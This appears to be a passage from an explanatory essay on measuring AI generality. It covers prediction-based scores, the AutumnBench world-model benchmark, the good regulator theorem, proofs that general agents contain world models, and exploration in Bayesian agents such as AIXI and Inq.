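Gamez also acknowledges that a program could raise its score by creating thousands of counters that each go up by one at every step, since it could predict them all correctly in any environment. Weighting each internal state by its connection to the outside world might prevent this. Guessing also earns points. In the corridor, an agent that assigns every press a success rate of 0.5 gets an average match of 0.80 before the adjustment for complexity, though it has learned nothing about how often presses work. Gamez suggests subtracting the score of a random guesser.

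*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reports Gamez's argument that many intelligence tests require people to predict the next item in a sequence, but it considers Gamez's prediction-based definition controversial because prediction alone does not easily account for intelligent behaviour. An agent that predicted everything correctly but never did anything useful could get a perfect score. That is consistent with Gamez's wish to separate understanding from action, but it makes the measure a poor guide to how broad an agent's competence is.

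### WorldTest: explore first, answer questions later

An examiner can test an agent's model without reading its probabilities by setting tasks that require knowledge of the environment. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such test, called WorldTest. The agent first interacts with an environment without receiving any reward. It can return to the starting state at any time and decides when to stop. It knows what type of task will follow, but not the details. The examiner then changes the environment or adds a goal, and scores only what the agent does.

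WorldTest removes the advantage of staying in a predictable room, since the examiner can ask about the next room. It also allows comparisons between people and programs that store knowledge in different forms. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, WorldTest doesn't penalise an agent for taking many actions while it learns.

AutumnBench puts the procedure into practice with 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble arcade or board games, while others imitate physical processes such as plant growth. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. Each world comes with three tasks:

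- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a partly hidden sequence and chooses which of six images completes the final frame.
- In change detection, one rule of the world changes during the test, and the agent has to identify the first step at which its observations could not have occurred under the old rules.
- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

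Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and tested five language models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 did best of the five. They later added Claude Opus 4.6. The bottom row of the table is an estimate of what an agent with no knowledge of the worlds could score.

| Test-taker | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (80th percentile on each problem) | – | – | – | 90.2% |
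| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | – | – | – | 27.5% |
| No knowledge | 17% | at least 16% | 39.9% | at least 24% |

Twenty people attempted each problem. The researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores as the human score, rather than the average, because many participants seemed not to be trying hard. If only five of the twenty solve a planning problem, the human score for it is still 100%. A typical participant would therefore score below the human figure of 90.2%, although the comparison does not show by how much. Each model had only one attempt per problem.

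The models' scores also need a downward correction, because random behavior earns some credit. Guessing among six images succeeds one time in six. In the planning tasks, an agent that pressed random keys for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 39.9% of the time on average. In change detection, random actions triggered the changed rule within 1,000 steps in 80% of cases, and the scoring formula gives about 0.2 even to an extremely late answer. An agent that acted at random for 1,000 steps and then named the last step would therefore average at least 0.16, if the test allowed runs of that length. o3's overall score is only slightly above what guessing and long runs of random actions could achieve, though a model that takes far fewer steps cannot benefit from chance as much.

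These results also come from older models. Newer models have done far better than Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, so they could also do much better on AutumnBench.

### What an AutumnBench score reflects besides the model

An agent's score depends on how well it uses its world model as well as on what the model contains, so a perfect model does not guarantee a perfect score. Warrier and colleagues built an agent with direct access to the program that runs each world, and it did significantly worse than the human benchmark on all three tasks. It planned by searching action sequences to a depth of only ten. To detect changes, it compared the original and altered worlds under the same random actions, so it could mistake a chance difference for a new rule. Its performance is a limit only for agents that use their predictions in these ways, although the researchers describe it as an upper limit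 for predictive approaches to the first two tasks.

Each world's program contains conditional rules, such as "when the agent clicks this object, change its colour". The share of these rules triggered during the free phase is a direct measure of exploration. People triggered 92.5% on average, while the averages for the original five models ranged from 69.3% to 82.5%. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more of the rules, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40.

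Exploration probably matters, but it cannot account for most of the gap. Claude 4 Sonnet triggered more rules than any other model in the original group, yet o3 outscored it. A model can also trigger a rule without understanding it. When new observations contradicted their earlier conclusions, the models often noticed the conflict but kept those conclusions anyway.

People and models also explored differently. About an eighth of people's actions were resets and another eighth were waits, while the two combined made up less than 7% of each model's actions. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before it, as one would to check whether the same actions have the same effect. The researchers suggest that people use resets as experiments, but did not test this, for example by forcing models to reset more often.

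*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) is a related test in which college students and newer models learn hidden game rules over repeated episodes. In its fixed games, the agents repeated themselves more than the students did, with an average similarity between consecutive action sequences of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the students. Repetition may be useful for checking a hypothesis but less useful for finding a better strategy, so an evaluator cannot judge exploration by its variety alone.

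The best human player led in two of the games, and Claude Opus 5.5, working through a coding tool, led in two others. In one of these, successful agents wrote programs to infer the hidden rules and checked the programs' predictions. Some human players tested less in later episodes, perhaps because testing took too much effort.

### Predict while it works, explore when it fails

An informal definition of generality turns prediction into a rule for behaviour:

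1. While the model predicts well enough to meet the agent's needs, follow it.
2. When the model fails, act at random.
3. When a random action works, add it to the model and return to step 1.

On this view, an agent is general if it behaves this way. The rule describes how an agent acquires competence, but it does not provide a score. It also does not specify what counts as a failure, which random actions the agent tries, or how much it remembers.

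A precursor of the idea in cybernetics is the homeostat, a machine that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the late 1940s and discussed in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It had four connected units, each with a needle that the others could move. While all the needles stayed near the middle, the machine kept its current settings. If a needle strayed too far, a switch in that unit stepped through 25 settings, whose values Ashby had picked at random, until the needles settled again. He called this property ultrastability.

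The homeostat explores when it fails and keeps what works. It doesn't predict anything, so it reacts only after a needle has gone out of range. It also doesn't store its solutions to earlier disturbances, so it may have to search again when a disturbance recurs. The predict-or-explore rule adds a model and a memory.

An ant in a smooth bowl is a harder case. It tries one path after another, then moves at random until it escapes or is exhausted. If it escapes, the record of what happened may be in a chemical trail rather than in the ant. In that case the ant alone fails the third step, but the ant and its trail together pass, and so does the colony that reads the trail. Whether the rule is satisfied depends on what counts as part of the agent, as it did with the harnesses in ARC-AGI-3.

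A dog that wants to get through a closed door may paw at it until it happens to hit the latch, then paw the latch on purpose the next time. The dog satisfies the rule, but it would do so even if it never learned anything else, so the rule does not measure breadth. To measure breadth, an evaluator would still need a list of problems and a weight for each.

### Noise and false confidence

Suppose an agent watches a display that shows heads or tails at random. The best possible model gives each a probability of one half, and its guesses are wrong half the time. If every wrong guess counts as a failure, the agent will explore forever, although it has nothing left to learn.

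A better criterion compares the agent's surprise with the surprise it should expect. One formula in Warrier and colleagues' paper signals a change when the log loss of a single observation exceeds a set multiple of the model's average expected loss. With a multiple of 2, the coin display never triggers a false alarm, because the actual and expected losses are always 1 bit. In the corridor, however, a failed press of L produces a loss of 3.32 bits when the expected loss is 0.47. After one press in ten, an agent with a perfect model would decide that its model had failed. Averaging the loss over many presses solves this.

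Comparing an agent's expected loss with its actual loss cannot detect ignorance that the agent has correctly expressed as uncertainty. For example, if a lamp strictly alternates between on and off, an agent that gives each state a probability of one half at every step expects to lose 1 bit per step and does lose 1 bit per step. Its model never appears to fail, so the agent could go on treating the lamp as random forever. Measuring missing information would expose the error, but only an evaluator who knows how the lamp works can calculate it.

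A failed action is also ambiguous because, as *Dual-Frontier* points out, the fault may lie in the agent's forecast or in the rule it used to choose the action. If the forecast was right but the agent chose badly, it needs to plan better rather than explore at random.

### The cost of random search

Even when an agent is right to explore, acting at random can take far too long. Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct choices between left and right, and gives no sign of progress. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so an agent choosing at random needs about a million tries on average, which would take about 243 days at one second per choice. Each additional choice doubles the number of tries, so a lock with 40 choices would need about a trillion.

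If the lock clicks after each correct choice and holds its position after a wrong one, random pressing opens it after about 40 presses. The agent and its rule are the same in both cases, but here the environment reveals more along the way. Prior knowledge can have a similar effect, for example if the agent has learned that locks from this maker always alternate between left and right.

Little and Sommer simulated three kinds of world and found that having to act from its current location slowed an agent's learning most where random movement kept returning it to the same few states. They compared an agent that acted at random with an imaginary one that could jump to any state before each action. In worlds with ten states, where every action could lead to any state, the random agent reduced its missing information about as fast as the jumping agent. It was much slower in mazes with 36 rooms,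 partly because 30 transporters kept sending it back to the same room. It also fell behind in the third kind of world, where one state attracted more transitions than the others.

The random agent's results in AutumnBench vary just as widely. Within 1,000 steps, it reached the planning goal every time in nine of the 43 worlds and never reached it in 13.

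## Whether a general agent must have a predictive model

Ashby's homeostat brought its needles back into range without predicting anything, but Ashby came to think that the best regulators need a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to prove this and concluded that a brain must model its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. If something similar holds for general agents, then measures of an agent's success and of its world model partly measure the same thing.

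### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system is in one of several states, a regulator responds, and the state and the response determine an outcome. The regulator's job is to keep the outcomes as uniform as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. They prove that, among the regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy, the simplest always give the same response to the same state.

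The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator sometimes caused one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could make the outcomes more uniform by causing the more common of the two more often, so it would not be optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can keep just one of them without loss.

The remaining rule assigns a response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system. This is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose a caretaker has to keep a floor dry by opening or shutting a window. If the window is always shut, the floor is always dry and the entropy is zero. The rule "shut in rain, shut in sunshine" assigns a response to each state of the weather, so it counts as a model of the weather even if the caretaker never looks outside.

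The word "must" is too strong in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A caretaker who shuts the window whenever it rains, but tosses a coin in sunshine to decide whether to shut it, keeps the floor as dry as one who follows a fixed rule. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators are equally successful, but call them unnecessarily complex. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, more than 1,700 works have cited the paper, though readers still dispute whether it shows what its title says.

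John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), called the title and summary misleading and proposed a repair. Its main idea, according to a summary in the discussion of that work, is to separate gathering information from using it. Suppose the caretaker writes a note in the morning for a colleague who cannot see the weather. In the evening, the colleague will be asked for a dry floor, fresh air or a watered window box. If every difference in the weather would change the best response to some request, the note has to record everything the caretaker could find out about the weather, and if it contains nothing superfluous, it records only that. Varied tasks therefore force the regulator to keep information about the system, whereas a constant response can be optimal for a single task.

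Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They treat the model as part of an observer's interpretation of a successful agent. This approach applies more widely, but an observer can always supply such an interpretation, so it is poor evidence that the agent has learned anything.

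### Competence at every goal up to a given depth

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result whose conditions a constant policy cannot meet so easily. They use "world model" to mean estimates of the transition probabilities, which are the same chances of each next state that the missing information measure scores.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and chooses its actions without randomness. The five-cell corridor meets all the conditions on the environment.

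The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and the depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal could be either to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, the robot should look for the engineer.

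The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

chance of achieving the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable chance

If the best policy succeeds 60% of the time and the failure rate δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. An agent can therefore have a low δ on a goal that even the best policy usually fails to achieve.

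Together, δ and n give another definition of generality. Like the characteristic curve, it requires success up to a level of difficulty, measured here by depth. The agent has to meet the standard on every goal, so the definition needs no weights, but one badly handled goal can give the agent a poor result. All the goals belong to a single environment, so an agent that is fully general in this sense may know nothing about environments other than the corridor.

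The theorem states that the agent's choices determine an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

for any n greater than 1 and δ less than 1.

### How the agent's choices reveal a probability

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a questioner wants to find out how often R works in the middle of the corridor, where the true probability is 0.6. The questioner gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

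- Press L now, and then have at most k of five presses of R in the middle succeed.
- Press R now, and then have more than k of the five succeed.

The opening press only commits the agent to one of the alternatives. After each of the five attempts, the agent has to return to the middle. It has no deadline, and it can reach the middle from anywhere, so a sensible policy returns with probability 1 however often a press fails. Its best chance of achieving the goal then depends only on how often R works. (Richens and colleagues check this by adding an imaginary action that takes the agent straight back. The extra action cannot make the best policy worse, and they show that a policy without it does equally well.)

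The number of successes follows the binomial distribution, the same one that describes repeated tosses of a biased coin.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best opening press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | R |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | R |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 | R |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | L |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | L |

An optimal agent switches from R to L at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the five attempts gives an estimate of 0.6, which happens to equal the true probability. But the agent would have switched at the same point for any probability between 0.50 and about 0.69, so five attempts give only a rough estimate. With 50 attempts, an optimal agent switches at k = 30, and it would do so only if the probability were between about 0.59 and 0.61.

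An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can choose the less likely alternative if that alternative's chance is at least 90% of the other's. It can therefore make mistakes only when the two chances are close, so it switches near the right value of k, though not necessarily at it. The formula's error bound comes from calculating how far the switch can be from that value.

Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one to press R in the middle and one for what happens next, and the opening press adds one more. Five attempts therefore need goals of depth 11, and 50 attempts need depth 101. The questioner recovers the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

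### Large and small probabilities under the bound

With δ = 0.1, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| True probability | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent whose chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible for every goal up to depth 10,001 must still encode a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.02. Richens and colleagues also show that when δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than in the general formula, roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

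The bottom row shows a weakness. At depth 101, an event that happens 1% of the time has a possible error of 0.015, which is larger than its probability. An agent that considers the event impossible can still bet optimally. In 50 attempts, an event with a probability below about 1.4% will more likely than not never occur, so the best bet is always that it will not happen. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth, or with a failure rate above zero, may never have to learn some rare transitions.

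How rare these events must be depends on which goals the agent has to handle. The proof uses only a few goals for each transition, while the theorem assumes competence at all goals up to depth n. The agent's choices on some of the other goals reveal more about rare events. For example, a questioner could ask the agent to choose between the 1% event happening on the next attempt and R succeeding nine times in a row (probability 0.6⁹, or about 1.01%). An optimal agent prefers the nine successes, but it prefers the rare event to ten successes (about 0.6%). If the questioner already knows how often R works, these two answers place the rare event's probability between 0.6% and 1.01%, using goals no deeper than 21. An agent competent at every goal of depth 101 would therefore have to know much more about rare events than the bound requires.

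### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in a given state. They trained agents on random trajectories of 500 to 10,000 steps. For each length, they trained 10 agents on different trajectories and averaged the results. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

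| Steps of training | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More training and deeper goals both reduced the error, but increasing the depth beyond 50 made little difference, probably because the agents' own knowledge was limited. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action 100 times on average. If a result has a true probability of 0.2, an estimate from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the error in the recovered model.

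The procedure also recovered a fairly accurate model when the theorem's assumptions did not hold, as long as the agent's average failure rate was low. At every depth tested, each agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. This result matters because real agents are much more likely to do well on average than on every goal.

Richens and colleagues built the agents in the experiment to estimate the transition probabilities from experience and to plan with those estimates. Every agent therefore had a model from the start, so the experiment does not test whether competence produces one. The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices, so the results show that one can recover a model from behaviour. Testing whether competence produces a model would require agents trained without an explicit one.

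### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem's bound gives no information for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a separate result about myopic agents, which pursue only goals decided by the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices cannot be used to bound any individual transition probability.

In the corridor, an agent in the middle that wants to be in cell 1 at the next step should press R, because L never leads there. R is the best choice whether it works 60% of the time or 1% of the time, so we can't infer the probability from the agent's behaviour. In general, a myopic agent needs only a table of the best action for each state and goal. The proof uses the fact that any such table would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have identical effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects.

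Myopic agents can still need some knowledge of their environment. The corridor agent has to know that R is more likely than L to take it to cell 1, but not by how much. The amount matters for sequences of steps, because an agent that chooses between one difficult step and several easier ones has to compare the probability of the difficult step with the product of the probabilities of the easier ones.

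### Random choices, hidden states and fewer goals

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts randomly and always sees the current state. Cifuentes removes both assumptions.

An agent that randomises between two alternatives may do reasonably well without knowing which is better. For example, an agent that tosses a coin to choose its first press and then pursues the chosen alternative as well as possible always achieves at least half of the best possible chance of success. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. Under that limit, the agent must favour the better alternative whenever the gap between the two is large enough, so the questioner looks for the point where the agent's preference changes.

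Writing N for the number of attempts, so that the depth is 2N + 1, the new bound is

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ))

With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this error bound is 0.12 for 50 attempts, compared with 0.07 for an agent that does not randomise. For five attempts it is 0.59, which guarantees nothing, since an estimate of 0.5 cannot be off by more than 0.5. The bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for any fixed failure rate below 0.5. An agent that randomises can therefore know less about the environment at a given depth, but it must still learn more as the goals get deeper.

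The same bound holds when the agent cannot see its state, even if every state looks the same. The agent only has to bet on the right alternative, because after the opening press it can act at random. It will eventually press R in the middle the required number of times, whether or not it knows where it is, and those presses will succeed as often as any other agent's.

Cifuentes points out that this depends on two features of the setting. First, the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If they referred only to what the agent observes, and all states looked alike, an optimal agent would need no knowledge of the transition probabilities. Second, the goals have no deadline. If speed mattered, wandering at random would no longer be optimal, and the result might not hold. The extension is mathematically correct but shows little about how much an agent with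 poor sensors must know to reach recognisable goals in a reasonable time.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of alternatives in each goal. In the original proof, "at most k of 50" stands for many possible sequences of successes and failures, and the two sides of the bet together cover all 2⁵⁰ of them, about a quadrillion. In the new proof, each goal has only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures.

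Suppose the questioner wants to know how often L works, and the true rate is 0.9. A single failure has a probability of 0.1. Twenty-one successes in a row have a probability of 0.109, and 22 have a probability of 0.098. An optimal agent will therefore bet on 21 successes over a single failure, but not on 22. From those two choices, the questioner can infer that the success rate is between about 0.897 and 0.901. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N, faster than 1/√N. This version covers agents with a failure rate below 0.5, but not agents that randomise.

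The improvement weakens the assumption about generality. An agent's behaviour reveals a model if the agent can choose sensibly between pairs of sequences, even if it cannot cope with enormous lists of alternatives.

### New goals and new environments

These results all concern new goals in a familiar environment. An earlier, related result by Richens and Everitt (2024) concerns changes to the environment itself. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model of the environment, meaning one that represents which features influence which others.

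Adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing goals in a fixed one. Suppose that pressing a button always makes a lamp light up and a buzzer sound at the same step. The transition probabilities are all an agent needs for any goal that involves the lamp and the buzzer as they are, but they are the same whether the lamp's circuit drives the buzzer or the buzzer's circuit drives the lamp. If somebody then removes the lamp, the buzzer will fall silent in the first case and keep working in the second. An agent that has never needed to tell the two cases apart has no basis for predicting which will happen.

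A transition model includes some causal information, because it describes the effects of the agent's own actions. If removing the lamp were one of those actions, the model would have to include the result. But the model can omit how features that change together depend on each other. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge their theorem implies.

Generality across goals differs from generality across environments, and a single score would hide the difference. An agent could handle every goal in the corridor and still be helpless after a repair that changed how often R works. Universal intelligence weights performance across many environments, so it tests for generality across environments, which the 2025 theorem does not.

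### Conditions that real agents and environments break

The theorem assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which rules out traps such as the pit beyond cell 2. An agent that might fall into the pit could not count on getting back for another attempt. Its chance of achieving a goal would then depend on the pit as well as on the transition in question, so its bets could no longer be used to isolate that transition's probability. The proof also lets agents retry for as long as they like. The theorem therefore does not cover environments in which mistakes are permanent, where an accurate model would be especially valuable.

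The demand for competence at every goal is hard to meet too, because small shortfalls multiply over a long sequence. An agent that achieves 99% of the best possible chance on each sub-goal achieves about 37% over 100 sub-goals and less than 1% over 500. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no limit below 100% can hold on a suboptimal agent's failure rate at every sequence length. The proof covers deterministic agents that respond only to the current state and the goal. Such agents cannot remember which sub-goals they have achieved, so their failure at long sequences is less surprising than it would be in an agent with a memory, but errors multiply in both.

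Lu and colleagues conclude that one should check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They test it on goals whose best achievable chance depends only on the transition in question. If the agent does well on these, its choices determine that probability with an error of at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ)

for a failure rate below 0.5. When δ is very small, this shrinks as 1/n. When δ is 0.1 and p is 0.5, however, the second term stays at 0.03 however large n becomes, whereas the 2025 bound keeps shrinking.

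They tested the method in a maze with 625 cells. The agent reliably found a nearly optimal route to both a key and a door when these were placed at transitions that had passed the check, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed. The check requires a trustworthy value for the true probability, from a simulator or recorded data, so it can confirm that an agent's model is right but cannot replace outside knowledge of the environment.

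We cannot tell from an agent's behaviour alone why it does badly. Suppose it bets on at most two successes out of five when R works 60% of the time. It may believe that R works less than half the time, or it may know the true rate and have miscalculated the odds. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that, for any agent that fails on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Richens and colleagues note that their procedure recovers the agent's own beliefs if the agent acts competently given those beliefs. An evaluator would have to know that this condition holds before inferring a wrong belief from a wrong answer.

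### An encoded model need not be a used one

The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities, but not that the agent consults them. A very large table listing the correct opening press for every bet would encode the fact that R works about 60% of the time, yet an agent could look up an entry without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model exists, not that the agent plans with it, and that they make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense.

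The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Many later agents learned their policies directly from experience, without a separate component for prediction. Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents cannot do without a model, because any agent that handles long sequences of goals must have learned one. They argue that this removes a key motivation for leaving out the separate component.

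The premise does not fully support that conclusion. Both methods have to acquire the information, but doing so may be easier by training a policy than by training a predictor and adding a planner. The theorem does not address training, so it does not show which method works better. The two methods are also less distinct than the dispute suggests because, as Zhu describes, a single system that makes conditional predictions can serve as both model and policy.

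### An accurate model without general competence

The theorem shows that a competent agent must have a model, but the converse does not follow. For example, a program could store the exact success rates for the corridor and still press L forever.

Richens and colleagues say that an accurate model can in principle be used to find a good policy for any well-defined goal. In a small environment such as the corridor, a computer can do this almost instantly. In chess, the rules are a perfect model of how each move changes the board, but someone who has only read them plays badly because it is hard to search through the consequences of each move. Similarly, the AutumnBench agent that had each world's program used it crudely.

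The goals used in the proofs make the gap wider than it first appears. Cifuentes showed that an agent can achieve them as often as possible by choosing the right opening press and then acting at random. Such an agent would reveal an accurate model of every transition but be useless for any task with a deadline. Competence at these goals proves that the agent can judge odds, but other tests are needed to show that it can get somewhere efficiently.

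Knowledge of the environment is therefore necessary but not sufficient for this kind of generality, and the agent must have it before it begins. The failure rate applies from the first step, so an agent placed in an unfamiliar corridor cannot qualify, however quickly it learns, because it cannot know that R works 60% of the time until it has pressed R. Chollet's measure could rank this agent very highly, but the theorem would apply to it only after it had learned enough to choose well among the bets. By then, either its designers must have built in the transition probabilities or the agent must have gathered evidence about them, including evidence about actions that brought no immediate reward.

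## How much exploration generality requires

An agent can gather direct evidence about an action only by taking it, and it may expect to lose more reward than it gains by doing so. It can therefore act optimally by its own beliefs and never learn what a general agent would need to know.

Suppose an agent has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and a switch that it can pull only once. After the pull, every reward is 1 if the environment is good and 0 if it is bad. An agent that gives the good environment a probability of 0.4 expects 0.4 per step from pulling the switch and 0.5 from the safe action, so it takes the safe action. The safe action gives 0.5 in both environments, so the agent learns nothing about the switch, its beliefs stay the same, and it never pulls the switch. If the environment is good, the agent gets half the reward it could have, even though it predicts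 each of its own rewards perfectly.

The switch looks unattractive at 0.4 because it is permanent. If the agent could return to the safe action after one bad step, the switch would be worth trying at any probability above about 4.8% when γ = 0.95, and above 0.1% when γ = 0.999. A more farsighted agent explores more, but for every discount factor below 1 there is some probability below which it won't try the switch.

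### Why AIXI explores too little

AIXI, the Bayesian agent with the highest universal intelligence, has the same weakness. Leike and Hutter credit Laurent Orseau with showing that AIXI's value does not approach the optimum in every computable environment. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes a small Bayesian agent that stops exploring even though none of its actions has permanent effects. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of one half to "forever" and divides the rest among the possible starting steps, with earlier ones more likely. Its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875,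 compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, however long the agent waits, because the first action provides no new evidence. The agent therefore never tries the second action again, and won't find out if it starts giving rewards at step 1,000.

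Dogmatic priors, which make an agent expect zero reward forever if it departs from a chosen policy, are an extreme version of this. In Leike and Hutter's construction, an agent that follows the policy whenever it expects a value above a threshold of 0.01 from it starts out 99% sure that departing would bring zero reward forever, and it is still 99% sure after following the policy for a million steps. In the five-cell corridor, an agent with a dogmatic prior in favour of L and a threshold of 0.05 could press L forever, earning about 0.06 per step when 0.36 is available.

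Other priors cause different failures. If the agent maximizes reward over only a fixed number of steps, a reference machine can scramble the agent's actions with a random key, so every action looks equally good in advance. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior the indifference prior. Leike's thesis adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from acting at all.

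### Agents that eventually act optimally

The property that AIXI lacks is asymptotic optimality. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every environment μ in the class,

V*(μ, history so far) − V(π, μ, history so far) → 0 with probability 1

where V* is the best value that any policy could achieve from that point on. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to 0. For example, suppose one slot machine pays out two thirds of the time and another one third, and an agent plays the worse machine only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By step 1,024 it has done so 11 times, about 1% of the total, and the share keeps falling. The agent is weakly but not strongly optimal here, because its value drops by the same amount at each of those steps, however rare they become.

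Both versions compare the agent with the best it could do from its present position, not from the start. In the switch example, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in both environments must eventually pull the switch, because otherwise it would earn 0.5 forever in the good environment, where 1 is possible. It can't tell the two environments apart beforehand, so it must also pull the switch in the bad one. There it earns 0 forever and still counts as optimal, since by then no policy could do better. If the good environment has a probability of 0.4, asymptotic optimality lowers the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.4.

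Some Bayesian agents explore enough to be weakly optimal in every computable environment. A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the switch example, it would have a 40% chance of pulling the switch in each round. A BayesExp agent starts a burst of exploration whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold.

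*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gave the first proof that an agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments with random events. The agent is called the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. An earlier result had ruled out every deterministic policy. A policy that makes random choices can let its chance of exploring fall to zero and still explore infinitely often. If the chance is 1/t at step t, the agent explores about 14 times in the first million steps and about 21 times in the first billion.

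However, a fixed schedule like this doesn't work in every environment. Suppose a useful option appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores at one of these steps on average over its lifetime, and has a 29% chance of exploring at none of them.

Inq relates exploration to what remains to be learned. At each step it considers expeditions, which are plans for the next m steps that maximise the expected information gain, or the expected change in its beliefs about which environment it is in. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

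min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, and it makes long expeditions rare. A one-step expedition has at most a 1 in 2 chance. For a three-step expedition, the chance is at most 1 in 36 at each step, and Inq decides afresh every time, so it completes the whole plan at most once in about 47,000 opportunities, unless it happens to take the same actions for other reasons. Committing to long expeditions in advance would be quicker, but Inq's value would then drop sharply each time it started one.

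The proof relies on the finite uncertainty in Inq's prior, which limits how much information Inq can gain, so its chance of exploring goes to 0. A Bayesian agent's predictions about its own behaviour become accurate. Because Inq takes every expedition with some probability, its predictions become accurate for all courses of action over any fixed number of steps. The guarantee requires that Inq does not become ever more farsighted, which holds if γ is constant.

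### Exploration potential

Inq values all information, including information that could never affect its choices. Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, proposes a measure of unfinished exploration that also takes reward into account:

EP = Σ w(ν) · |V(π_ν, ν) − V̂(π_ν)|

The sum runs over the environments ν that the agent considers possible, and w(ν) is the probability it currently gives to each. The policy π_ν is optimal in ν, V is its true value there, and V̂ is the agent's estimate of that value. Exploration potential is therefore the expected error in the agent's value estimates for the policies that might be optimal.

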